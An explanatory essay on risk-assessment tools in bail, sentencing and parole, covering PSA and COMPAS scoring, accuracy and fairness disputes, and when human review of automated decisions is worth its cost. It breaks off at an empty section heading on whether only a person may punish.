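# High-Stakes Automated Decisions: Criminal Sentencing and the Case for Human Involvement

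## Which decisions are at issue and how risk scores enter them

A high-stakes decision is one that can take away a person's life, liberty or something of similar weight. Judges make such decisions daily when they hold people in jail before trial or set prison terms, as do parole boards when they grant or refuse early release. Many of these officials, especially in the United States, now see a risk score, which is a number or band that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend, be arrested again or miss court. The score is usually a decision aid, meaning that it informs a person who keeps the authority to decide. In an automated decision, a rule or model fixes the outcome and no person is free to decide otherwise in the individual case. Philosophers, legislators, courts and experimenters disagree about whether decisions of this weight must stay with a person, and about why. Most of the evidence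 concerns bail, sentencing and parole, and decisions to kill in war are the extreme case.

### One defendant and three decisions

In a hypothetical case, police in an American county arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has one conviction for a misdemeanor (a minor offence), missed a court hearing last year, and still faces an earlier shoplifting charge.

At the bail stage, a judge decides whether a defendant accused of theft waits for trial at home or in jail. If jailed, he may lose months of freedom, and perhaps his job, though no court has convicted him. The judge may well receive a pretrial risk score. *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, an online survey of pretrial tools, counts 11 entire states and 178 counties elsewhere that use one of the common national instruments. The best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the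 tool, promised in the leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* that a judge would always make the final decision.

If a defendant pleads guilty or a jury convicts him, a judge sets the sentence, which may be years long. A probation officer often writes a presentence report first. In Michigan, that report can include scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and the state's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) links their use to recommending programmes that reduce reoffending. But the judge also has to consider what the defendant deserves and what would deter others, and a risk score measures neither. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS on condition that the score not determine the sentence.

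Later, a parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of his term outside prison. A risk score can inform that decision and, after release, how closely an officer supervises him. Newer projects go beyond a one-off score. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie and Wallace, 2026) describes a federally funded system, IDRACS, that analyses behaviour, treatment attendance and surroundings in real time while people are under supervision.

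A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can be used at any of these points without producing a score. According to Wroblewski (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, courts now encounter LLMs used to summarise records, draft documents and help with legal analysis. These seemingly clerical uses can still affect a decision, because a judge who reads a summary instead of a 200-page file may have no way of knowing what the model left out.

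### From advice to rule

How much a risk score influences a decision depends on the rules for using it, so the same score can have a small or large role. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* favors a limited role, warning against using the PSA as a deterministic tool that replaces case-by-case judgment.

The score does not specify what a judge should do, however. Places that adopt the PSA must therefore first write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports the tool's users. In the same organization's leaflet *Public Safety Assessment*, which Fresno County, California, distributes, a defendant with low scores is released on a promise to return. One with scores of 5 and 6 out of 6 is also released, with support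 from pretrial services. A harsher county could assign jail to the same scores. Much of the policy is therefore in the matrix, which people write before any particular defendant appears.

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), published by the tool's developer, Northpointe, tells agencies that staff should disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the computer does not account for. Staff should also record their reasons so that supervisors can monitor them. Keeping this record is sensible, but it makes agreeing with the system easier, since only officers who disagree have to explain their decision.

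Nominal review is further along the spectrum. A person signs off without the authority, information, time or incentive to change the outcome, though the score is still formally a decision aid. Louisiana is at the far end, because a risk score alone can now make a prisoner there ineligible for parole.

### How a points-based tool works

The PSA is a very simple predictive tool. Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it between 2011 and 2013 under contract to the Arnold foundation. A factsheet from Stanford Law School (2019) describes how. They started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions and used about 750,000 of them, all involving defendants who had been free for at least part of the time before trial. They tested hundreds of factors, including drug use, mental health, family situation and employment. They kept nine, all drawn from the current case, the defendant's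 age and his criminal history. Interview answers did not improve the predictions, so the PSA does not require an interview.

The points come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The developers took those multipliers (odds ratios) and rounded them to make scoring easier. The full points tables appear in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can score the man who stole the car:

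| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge open at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| **Total points** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Reported result** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |
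| **Rate at that score in the development data** | 31% | 48% | 2.5% |

His remaining answers (no felony conviction, no violent conviction, no older missed hearing, no past sentence to incarceration) all score zero. The sum is simple enough to do by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits hand scoring to avoid errors. It also prohibits combining the three results into one and requires the report to show the answer on every factor, so a defence lawyer can check the whole calculation.

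If the man had been 23, he would have had two fewer points and a new-arrest score of 4, for which the development rate was 30% instead of 48%. The difference is this large because the tool sorts ages into two bands, not because a person's risk falls that much on turning 23. Three of his seven points come from the open shoplifting charge, and he may be innocent of it. If prosecutors had dropped that charge before the car theft, he would have scored 3, with a rate of 23%.

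The violence flag deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It appears at scores of 4, 5 and 6 on the violence scale, where the rates of new violent arrest were 4.3%, 6.1% and 11.1%. People with the flag were a riskier group than people without it. But even at the top score, almost nine in ten had no new violent arrest, which most people would not guess from the words "violence flag" on a court document.

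Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists counties that use it, including Los Angeles and Dallas. Some of the listed counties adopted it only in 2026.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from 1998 and measures much more than the PSA. Its core version has 41 scales, many of them for needs such as housing or drug treatment, and agencies choose which to use at each stage. Its risk scores are calculated in much the same way as the PSA's. For violent reoffending, the software multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds the results. The inputs are current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. Both ages have negative weights, so being older now or at first arrest lowers the score. Northpointe's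 guide gives this formula without the weights, so a defendant cannot recalculate the score as he could with the PSA.

COMPAS then converts the raw result to a decile, a rank from 1 to 10 within a comparison group of offenders. Deciles 1 to 4 are usually labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. An 8 means the person scored above roughly 70% of the comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. The same raw result could fall in a different decile if a different comparison group were used.

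Some results look wrong to the people who have to use them. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man whose several arrests for assault and other violent offences put him in the top decile for history of violence. He was first arrested at 33 and has always complied with supervision, and his score for future violence is in decile 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, it would be in decile 8. Northpointe left the current offence out of the score because it found that including it did not help predict general violence. That choice may be statistically sound, but it means that a judge sentencing someone for a brutal assault can receive a low violence score, and needs to know why.

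Neither tool is what most people now picture when they hear "AI". In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on judges and risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most deployed instruments use classical statistics. The only working exception they found was at the Pennsylvania parole board, which used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the output of many decision trees. They suggest that the older methods persist because machine learning gains most from rich data such as images or text, while a risk tool typically uses a handful of facts such as age, criminal record and employment. The evidence from simulations that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed, and it is harder to explain in court.

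### How accurate the scores are

Researchers mostly report a risk tool's accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. They prefer the AUC because the share of predictions that come true can be badly misleading. If 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right 95% of the time.

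Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. For nine tools used at sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, which is very good. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.75, so much of the wider spread is probably noise from small samples. At an AUC of 0.70, a tool misranks about three in ten pairs of people with different outcomes. Northpointe's guide classes 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong", though a weaker description would also be fair.

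When New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services tested COMPAS on people on probation, the AUC was 0.71. Police rearrested 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group and 53.8% of the high-risk group. This ordering is useful, but 46% of the people in the high-risk group had no new arrest.

A good AUC shows that a tool ranks people in roughly the right order of risk, but not that it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to have the predicted outcome. Very few validation studies report calibration errors. Most studies count new arrests or convictions as the outcome, but many crimes never come to police attention, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on who offends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts record regardless of what the police do.

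### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS and race

To act on a score, someone has to pick a threshold above which a person counts as high risk. A false positive is someone flagged as high risk who would not have offended, and a false negative is someone not flagged who does offend. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no one can determine from statistics how many people it is acceptable to jail needlessly to prevent one crime.

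The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica examined how these errors differed by race by comparing COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabeled white defendants as low risk. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that about the same share of flagged defendants of each race reoffended. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports similar shares, 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants.

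ProPublica's two-year sample mistakenly included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) put the true reoffending rate at 36.2% rather than 45.1%. The correction lowers the 59% and 63% figures but barely changes the false positive rates, so the racial gap in wrongful flags remains.

Both sides calculated correctly, and a small example shows how that is possible. In one group of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and in another group of 100, 20 do. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, which is 30 people in the first and 12 in the second. If 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, it must have flagged 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. It therefore wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%, and 8 of the 80 in the second, a rate of 10%.

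So a flag means exactly the same thing in both groups, and a harmless person in the first group is still four times as likely to get one. The general relation is

false positive rate = share of reoffenders caught × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders).

The first two terms are equal for both groups here (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4), so the gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the last term, which is 50/50 for the first group and 20/80 for the second. If the first group must also have a 10% false positive rate, the tool can flag only 5 of the 50 people in it who would not reoffend. If it could still catch 30 reoffenders, 86% of flagged people in that group would reoffend, against 60% in the other, so a flag would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. No tool can equalise the false positive rate, the share of reoffenders caught and the share of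 flagged people who reoffend all at once, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no errors.

Choosing between these measures is a moral question. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would never have reoffended cares about his chance of being wrongly flagged. The reoffending rates in the formula are also arrest rates, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the tool treats that difference as a difference in risk. The studies mostly find that the tools meet the judge's standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies which found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups, though three studies reported worse performance for defendants of colour. They caution that a comparison of error rates might have given a different result.

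A human judge who caught the same share of reoffenders as the tool, with the same proportion of correct flags, would produce the same 40% and 10%. Replacing the tool with a person therefore does not remove the conflict, although it may make it much harder to see.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about risk scores often conclude that courts should use a tool just because it predicts well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide that inference into three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens when people receive its advice and still make the decision. They compare the sequence to drug trials, which first test basic safety, then compare the drug with existing treatment, and then examine its effects on patients.

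An AUC measures only how well the tool predicts. Comparing the tool with a judge is harder, partly because the two use different information. A judge can notice remorse or a gang tattoo that no database records, but can also be swayed by demeanour or fatigue. The comparison is also hard because no one observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and because a judge may impose prison to punish a serious crime, without predicting anything. Even a tool that clearly predicts better than judges may leave decisions unchanged if judges disregard it, or make them worse if judges follow it in cases where they have relevant information that it lacks.

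## Reasons from stakes and reasons from difficulty

People who want a judge rather than a machine to decide who goes to jail give two kinds of reason, often together. A difficulty-based reason for human review is that the machine is likely to make mistakes and a person would do better, so it no longer applies once the machine makes fewer mistakes than a person. A stake-based reason for human involvement rests on what the affected person can lose, and would still apply if the machine made fewer mistakes than any judge. The two are easy to confuse in criminal justice, where most decisions are both high-stakes and difficult.

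Guidance for courts tends not to separate reasons based on stakes from reasons based on difficulty. A checklist in UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* has a single question on whether a use of AI involves high stakes, vulnerable people, novel situations or high levels of emotion. High stakes, unlike novel situations, are not a reason to expect mistakes. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reproduces a table from the National Center for State Courts, an American body that advises courts. The table lists incarceration, family relations and health beside an instruction not to use AI, which, taken literally, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

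Stakes and difficulty can come apart, as one example of each combination shows:

| | Easy judgment | Hard judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Did this driver pay for parking? | Is an in-ground trampoline "landscaping" under an insurance policy? |
| **High stakes** | Can an electric shock correct this heart rhythm? | Should this defendant wait for trial in jail? |

UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* recounts that one of the judges in an American appeal asked an AI model about the trampoline question. The answer affected little beyond an insurance claim, but a reasonable person could read the disputed word either way.

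Automated external defibrillators, found in many gyms and railway stations, diagnose heart rhythms without a doctor. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed. The device analyses the heart's electrical activity and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct. On most models the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, but the device has already made the diagnosis. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves. Although a life is at stake, nobody proposes that a cardiologist confirm the reading first, because the patient would probably be dead before one arrived.

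So high stakes alone do not require a human decision. The defibrillator acts for the patient while a court acts against the defendant, and philosophers who think only a person may condemn someone would emphasize this difference. But the difference is in what the decision does to a person, not in how much he can lose.

The example also shows that the difficulty of a judgment varies with who makes it. Most bystanders could not read a heart trace at all. A reason based on difficulty therefore depends on the gap between the machine's error rate and the person's, regardless of how hard the case looks from outside.

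### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a machine decides and someone proposes that a person check every decision. Let L be the loss from one wrong decision and c the cost of checking one case. If checking lowers the error rate from m to h, it saves L × (m − h) per case on average, so it pays when

L × (m − h) > c.

If review costs $200 a case and cuts errors from 10% to 8%, reviewing a hundred cases costs $20,000 and prevents two errors. Review is therefore worth the money if an error does more than $10,000 of harm. A wrongful month in jail probably does that much harm, while a wrong parking fine does far less. Putting a price on a month of someone's freedom is awkward, but any court that can afford only a limited number of reviews already does so implicitly.

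Now suppose review raises the error rate to 12%, perhaps because reviewers reject good recommendations more often than bad ones. Then m − h is negative, so review does harm at any stake, and the harm grows as the stake rises. When an error costs $10,000, the extra errors cost an average of $200 per review, on top of the $200 fee. When an error costs $1 million, they cost an average of $20,000 per review. In that situation, higher stakes strengthen the case for leaving the decision to the machine.

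*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) gives one anecdote against human involvement and one for it. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that located defective water pipes, and the people who took over found them at a far lower rate. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check, which came to light only when one person took the trouble to look into it. Taylor's story, though the more moving of the two, is weak evidence for human review as a general practice. To know whether review reduces errors, one would also have to count the correct results it overturns.

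The cost of review includes delay, and delay can grow with the stake. Waiting for the cardiologist uses up part of the same life that her check should protect. Write the cost as c = f + kL, where f is the fee and k is the share of the stake that the wait destroys. Dividing by L turns the condition into

m − h > k + f/L.

As L grows, the delay still matters even though the fee no longer does. If waiting for the cardiologist lowers the patient's chance of survival by 33 percentage points, the cardiologist has to lower the error rate by more than that to justify the wait, which is impossible if the device is wrong less than 33 percent of the time. Delay also harms a defendant who sits in jail while someone reviews his bail decision, though the harm is smaller.

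### Which cases to refer to a person

Checking every case is often a bad idea even where checking some of them would be a very good one. Let m(x) be the chance that the machine gets a particular case x wrong, and h(x) the chance that a person would. Leaving the case with the machine has an expected cost of m(x)L, and referring it has an expected cost of h(x)L + c. So the court should refer the case when

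m(x) > h(x) + c/L.

With a $200 fee, the person's error rate has to be lower than the system's by 20 percentage points if an error costs $1,000, by 2 points if it costs $10,000, and by 0.02 points if it costs $1 million. As the cost of an error, L, grows, the rule approaches giving the case to whichever of the two errs less often. High stakes therefore justify paying for a person only if that person errs less often than the system.

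In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual. The machine errs in 5% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the unusual ones, while a human judge errs in 8% and 20%. Sending only the unusual cases to the judge results in 65 mistakes, compared with 85 if the machine decides every case and 92 if the judge does. A court that compared only the overall error rates of the machine and the judge would miss this option.

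The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is too unsure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats Chow's rule as the special case in which whoever receives the rejected cases always gets them right. This assumption sets h(x) to zero, so the rule becomes "refer when m(x) > c/L". Higher stakes then send more cases to a person, until eventually she gets every case in which the machine could be wrong. Much of the popular argument for human judges in grave matters seems to follow Chow's rule without stating the assumption that the judge is infallible.

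Later work on "learning to defer" drops the assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier alongside a "rejector", which decides whether to predict or pass the case to an expert. They need only samples of the expert's past decisions. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) summarizes the best possible rule as following whoever has the highest confidence, where an expert's confidence is the chance that the expert is right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, with several experts available, the model should keep a case whenever it is at least as likely to be right as the best of them.

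A machine's uncertainty therefore does not justify referral on its own. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Among people with the same score as the 21-year-old car thief, 48% were arrested again, which is about as uncertain as a forecast can be. A judge who meets him may also predict no better than chance, in which case referral costs money without improving anything.

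The human error rate can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the rule to experts whose reliability varies over time, so the comparison must use their reliability when the decision is made. A judge may make more errors at the end of a long day. More worryingly, if machines take all the ordinary cases, judges could lose the practice that made them good at the unusual ones, and a division of labour that was right at first would become wrong.

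All of this needs a right answer to compare decisions with. Missed court dates provide one, but a sentence usually has none, because no later event can show that four years was correct and five was an error. So m(x) and h(x) are undefined for sentencing until somebody specifies what the offence deserves, which is most of the dispute. Huq would keep machines out of decisions that have no measurable quantity to predict and those that involve morally charged judgments. Elsewhere he rejects a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His exclusions depend on the type of question, so they would apply equally to trivial and grave decisions of that type.

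### Harm that an appeal cannot undo

In the calculations so far, the size of the loss has only magnified a difference in error rates. Grave losses have other features that might matter separately. The most obvious is irreversibility, which matters because most systems rely on appeals to correct their mistakes.

Let a be the chance that an appeal catches an error and r the share of the loss that a successful appeal restores. The expected loss is then

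m × L × (1 − a × r).

Suppose the error rate is 10%, an error costs $50,000, and appeals catch 60% of errors. Without appeals, the expected loss is $5,000 a case. If the loss is money and a successful appeal restores 90% of it, the expected loss falls to $2,300. If the loss is two months in jail, valued at the same $50,000, and release with compensation restores perhaps 10% of it, the expected loss falls only to $4,700. An appeal after an execution restores nothing, so appeals reduce that loss only if they are decided before the sentence is carried out.

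Decisions that could cause irreversible harm should therefore be checked before they are carried out. People help build every system that makes automated decisions, so Huq thinks claims to a human decision are better understood as claims about *when* a person takes part.

But this is a reason for a second check, which need not be done by a human. A separate tool built from other data could do it, or a rule could postpone every severe outcome for a week while the defence looks for mistakes. The argument is also weaker in bail cases than it first appears, because a judge who releases a man who then kills someone cannot undo that either. Delaying the decision is not a safe option, since the defendant must be either detained or released in the meantime.

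### One flaw in a thousand cases

Replacing a court's many judges with one tool also changes how errors cluster. Suppose 1,000 judges decide one case each, and each has an independent 10% chance of error. On average, 100 decisions will be wrong. The standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), about 9.5, so the number of wrong decisions will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

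If one tool instead decides all 1,000 cases, with a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every decision wrong, the expected number of errors is still 100. But the actual number is either 0 or 1,000, and the standard deviation is 300.

A single defendant has a 10% chance of a wrong result either way, but shared errors are worse in aggregate. An appeal court with room for 150 cases a year can handle 100 scattered mistakes but not 1,000. A shared flaw may also affect the same kind of person every time. In India, where most prisoners are still awaiting trial, DW warns that even small shifts in how risk is interpreted could affect thousands of lives.

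Shared errors do have the advantage of leaving a pattern. ProPublica could examine COMPAS's false positives by race because a single tool had scored thousands of people in the same county. A similar fault in the unrecorded hunches of a hundred judges would have been much harder to find, and correcting it would have meant persuading each of them.

Judges' errors are not independent either, since judges attend similar law schools and read the same precedents. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes √(90 × (1 + 999ρ)). A correlation of just 0.01 raises it from 9.5 to about 31. That is still far below 300, so the concern about a single tool remains, but the difference in correlation between the tool's errors and the judges' is one of degree.

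A second look would help if the checker made different mistakes from the tool. Suppose each errs on 10% of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and when only one is wrong, they disagree and someone can investigate. If the checker is a copy of the tool, both are wrong in 10% of cases and they never disagree.

One reason to favor a human here is that, at present, a person is probably the available checker that least resembles the tool. That could change, and it holds only while the person reaches her own view. A judge who adopts whatever the machine wrote repeats its errors, so she adds almost nothing as a check. R Street Institute describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and allegations, and attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too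 much on automated systems.

### How sure to be before detaining someone

High stakes can also be a reason for caution, meaning that a court should demand more certainty before it does something severe. This can be made exact. Let p be the chance that a defendant would offend if released. Let W be the loss from detaining someone who would not have offended, and R the loss from releasing someone who does. Detention has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × W < p × R, which rearranges to

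p > W / (W + R).

If a wrongful detention counts ten times as much as a wrongful release, the court should detain someone only when the predicted risk is above 10/11, or about 91%. With equal weights the threshold is 50%, and at a hundred to one it is about 99%. Lawyers will know the ten-to-one ratio from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But he was writing about convictions, which concern what someone has already done, so a legislature that accepts his ratio for verdicts could still choose another for predictions.

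The formula also works in reverse, to find the ratio implied by an existing practice. In the PSA's development data, 11.1% of people with the top violence score had a new violent arrest. If those figures hold locally, a county that jails everyone with that score is acting as if a wrongful release were at least eight times as bad as a wrongful detention. That is nearly the reverse of Blackstone's ratio. It may be defensible when the feared crime is a killing, but it is much harder to defend when the feared crime is a minor fight. In either case, the officials who wrote the policy should have to state the ratio and argue for it.

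The derivation questionably assumes that detaining a man who *would* have offended does him no harm. If two months in jail are as bad for him as for anyone else, W applies to every detainee and the condition becomes p × R > W. With W at ten times R, no probability would be high enough to justify detention. Choosing between the two versions means deciding whether a man who would commit a crime, but has not yet done so, keeps his full claim to liberty, which is a moral question that better data on rearrests will not resolve.

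A risk tool can estimate p, but someone has to choose W and R. If each judge uses her own ratio, defendants with the same risk can get different results in different courtrooms. If a vendor's cut-offs set the ratio, a company has made the choice without a public mandate. A legislature or county board seems best placed to choose, because it can set the ratio openly and voters can punish it for choosing badly. One ratio would not suit every feared crime, so the legislature or board would need to set several ratios or leave judges some discretion. This is an argument for people choosing the ratio in advance, but it does not require a person to decide each case.

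In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Chakravarti (2026), who studies juries, objects to any cut-off of this kind. Her example is the film *Mercy*, in which an AI court will execute a police officer unless he can lower his "guilt score" from 97.5% to 92%. (By the arithmetic above, a 92% threshold counts a wrongful execution as 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which seems low.) She argues that a tool measures the amount of uncertainty, while jurors must judge its quality and decide whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is insufficient.

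She is right that a single number leaves out the reason for doubt. Two defendants can each have a 92% probability of guilt, one because four witnesses disagree slightly and the other because nobody has yet tested the DNA. In the second case, the court should order the test before deciding. But a procedure can include "get more evidence" as a third option, and a machine might be able to tell when to choose it. Her point about doubt therefore supports a second look. She also claims that feeling the gravity of punishing a possibly innocent person is an essential part of judgment. That claim is about condemnation, so lower error rates would not answer it.

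### A legal test that weighs stakes, error and cost

American constitutional law has a test that uses much the same factors as the review inequality. The U.S. Supreme Court set it out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case that involved no automated decision. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped the payments anyway. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

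The Court held that three factors generally determine what procedure the government owes someone in such a case:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of an erroneous deprivation under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard

These correspond roughly to L, to m and m − h, and to c.

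Eldridge lost on all three factors. On stakes, the Court compared him with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who were entitled to a prior hearing because an interruption in benefits might deprive them of "the very means by which to live". Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a claimant who won later would receive the missed payments. On error, disability decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court thought were well suited to written review, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether a witness was believable. On cost, the Court expected most people to demand a hearing if their payments continued until it took place.

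Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The government put the rate at 3.3% by dividing reversals at the later stages by all denials of benefits, including those nobody appealed. If a prior hearing cost $200 and caught every such error, it would be worth its cost once the harm of waiting exceeded about $340 at the first rate, or about $6,060 at the second. The first rate is too high for a hearing open to everyone, since people who appeal tend to have stronger cases, but the second may be too low, since some people with good cases never appeal. A reversal also doesn't always prove an earlier error, because claimants could submit new evidence. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not controlling, which seems fair.

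The weakest part of the opinion is about irreversibility. By the Court's own account, more than a year passed between the end of payments and a decision after a hearing. In dissent, Justice Brennan noted an indication in the record that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. In terms of the appeal formula, the majority assumed that r was close to 1, but it was far lower for this family because back pay would not return their house.

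The majority answered that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape procedural rules. That amounts to using average error rates rather than m(x) and h(x). Using averages is cheaper and lets people know in advance what procedure they will get, but it disadvantages people whose cases are unlike the average, who could include those with the most to lose.

Applied to an automated decision, the test would favour human review when a person would prevent enough errors to justify the expense. It gives no weight to a human decision as such. The U.S. Supreme Court added, however, that more is involved than an ad hoc weighing of burdens, and that a person facing serious loss must have notice of the case against him and an opportunity to meet it. The three factors cannot settle whether someone has really had that opportunity when only a machine receives his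 answer.

### Giving machines only the simple cases

A popular compromise is to let machines decide simple cases and leave the rest to people. Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference that AI could be used for straightforward matters such as traffic or parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases*). Dixon, whom the ABA Journal interviewed, expects AI judging to begin with brief, document-based hearings where nobody's credibility is in question, and with routine hearings where the main task is to check whether a statute applies.

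Stuff's *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026), an article by a University of Galway doctoral researcher first published in The Conversation, opposes letting AI decide such cases and gives several examples of its proposed or actual use in courts. Geoffrey Vos, then described as Britain's second most senior judge, suggested in 2024 that AI could save time on "broadly mechanical decisions" such as the amount of a pension. Estonia has a semi-automated process, overseen by human clerks, for claims of up to €7,000. A Frankfurt court tested Frauke, a system that prepares draft text from which judges assemble their verdicts in air-passenger claims. Taiwan piloted a tool that drafts entire rulings, including the verdict, for a judge to approve or change.

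Taiwan's tool handles drink-driving and aiding fraud. These cases may well be simple, but they are criminal, and a conviction is far more serious than a parking ticket. A court that selects cases because they are easy will sometimes select grave ones, which should concern anyone who thinks stakes can matter independently of difficulty.

There is some reason to expect machines to apply rules well. In one of Eric Posner's experiments, described by UChicago News, AI models made no mistakes in applying the rules for choosing between jurisdictions' laws, while human judges made some. The problem is that someone must first recognise which cases are simple. Stuff's central objection is that what counts as simple, routine or mechanical is itself a human decision, and that a benefits dispute can look straightforward on paper yet matter enormously to the claimant.

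When cases are sorted by difficulty, a few sorting mistakes can cause a large share of the machine's errors. Suppose a clerk marks 900 cases as simple and is right about 855 of them. The machine errs in 2% of the truly simple cases and in 40% of the 45 that only looked simple. It makes about 17 mistakes in the first group and 18 in the second, so the 5% of cases that the clerk misfiled produce more than half of the errors.

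Such cases are hard to spot because the complication is often missing from the file. A parking record may show that a car stood in a restricted bay for forty minutes but not that the driver was giving first aid to a stranger. A machine given only the record will produce a wrong answer with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to identify these cases. Ehrlich (2026), a lawyer, describes a related problem in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* He thinks AI suits the routine application of settled law and that judges should decide conflicts of values. But he admits that some cases appear routine until a judge sees the result of applying the rules and finds it unacceptable. He wants lawyers to point these cases out, which is sensible but doesn't help people without lawyers.

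A court could instead let anyone transfer his case to a judge on request. This would use information that no sorter has, since the driver knows about the first aid even if the file omits it. It would work badly for people who do not realise they can ask, or who cannot explain themselves on paper, a difficulty that *Goldberg* recognised among welfare recipients. The court could catch some of the cases this misses by also sending a random 5% of the "simple" cases to judges. It would then learn how often the sorting fails, and could estimate m(x) and h(x) from cases that both the automated system and a judge had decided, at least where the law supplies a right answer.

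Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, would divide the work differently. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI can be valuable for managing and summarising large volumes of material, particularly in complex cases, but that humans should always do the judging. On that view, the hardest cases might involve the most machine assistance, but a human would judge every case, even a parking dispute.

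Stuff also objects that simple-case schemes create a two-tier system, in which some people present their case to a judge while a machine handles everyone else's. This objection would hold even if the clerk sorted every case correctly and the machine made no mistakes.

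## Arguments that only a person may punish

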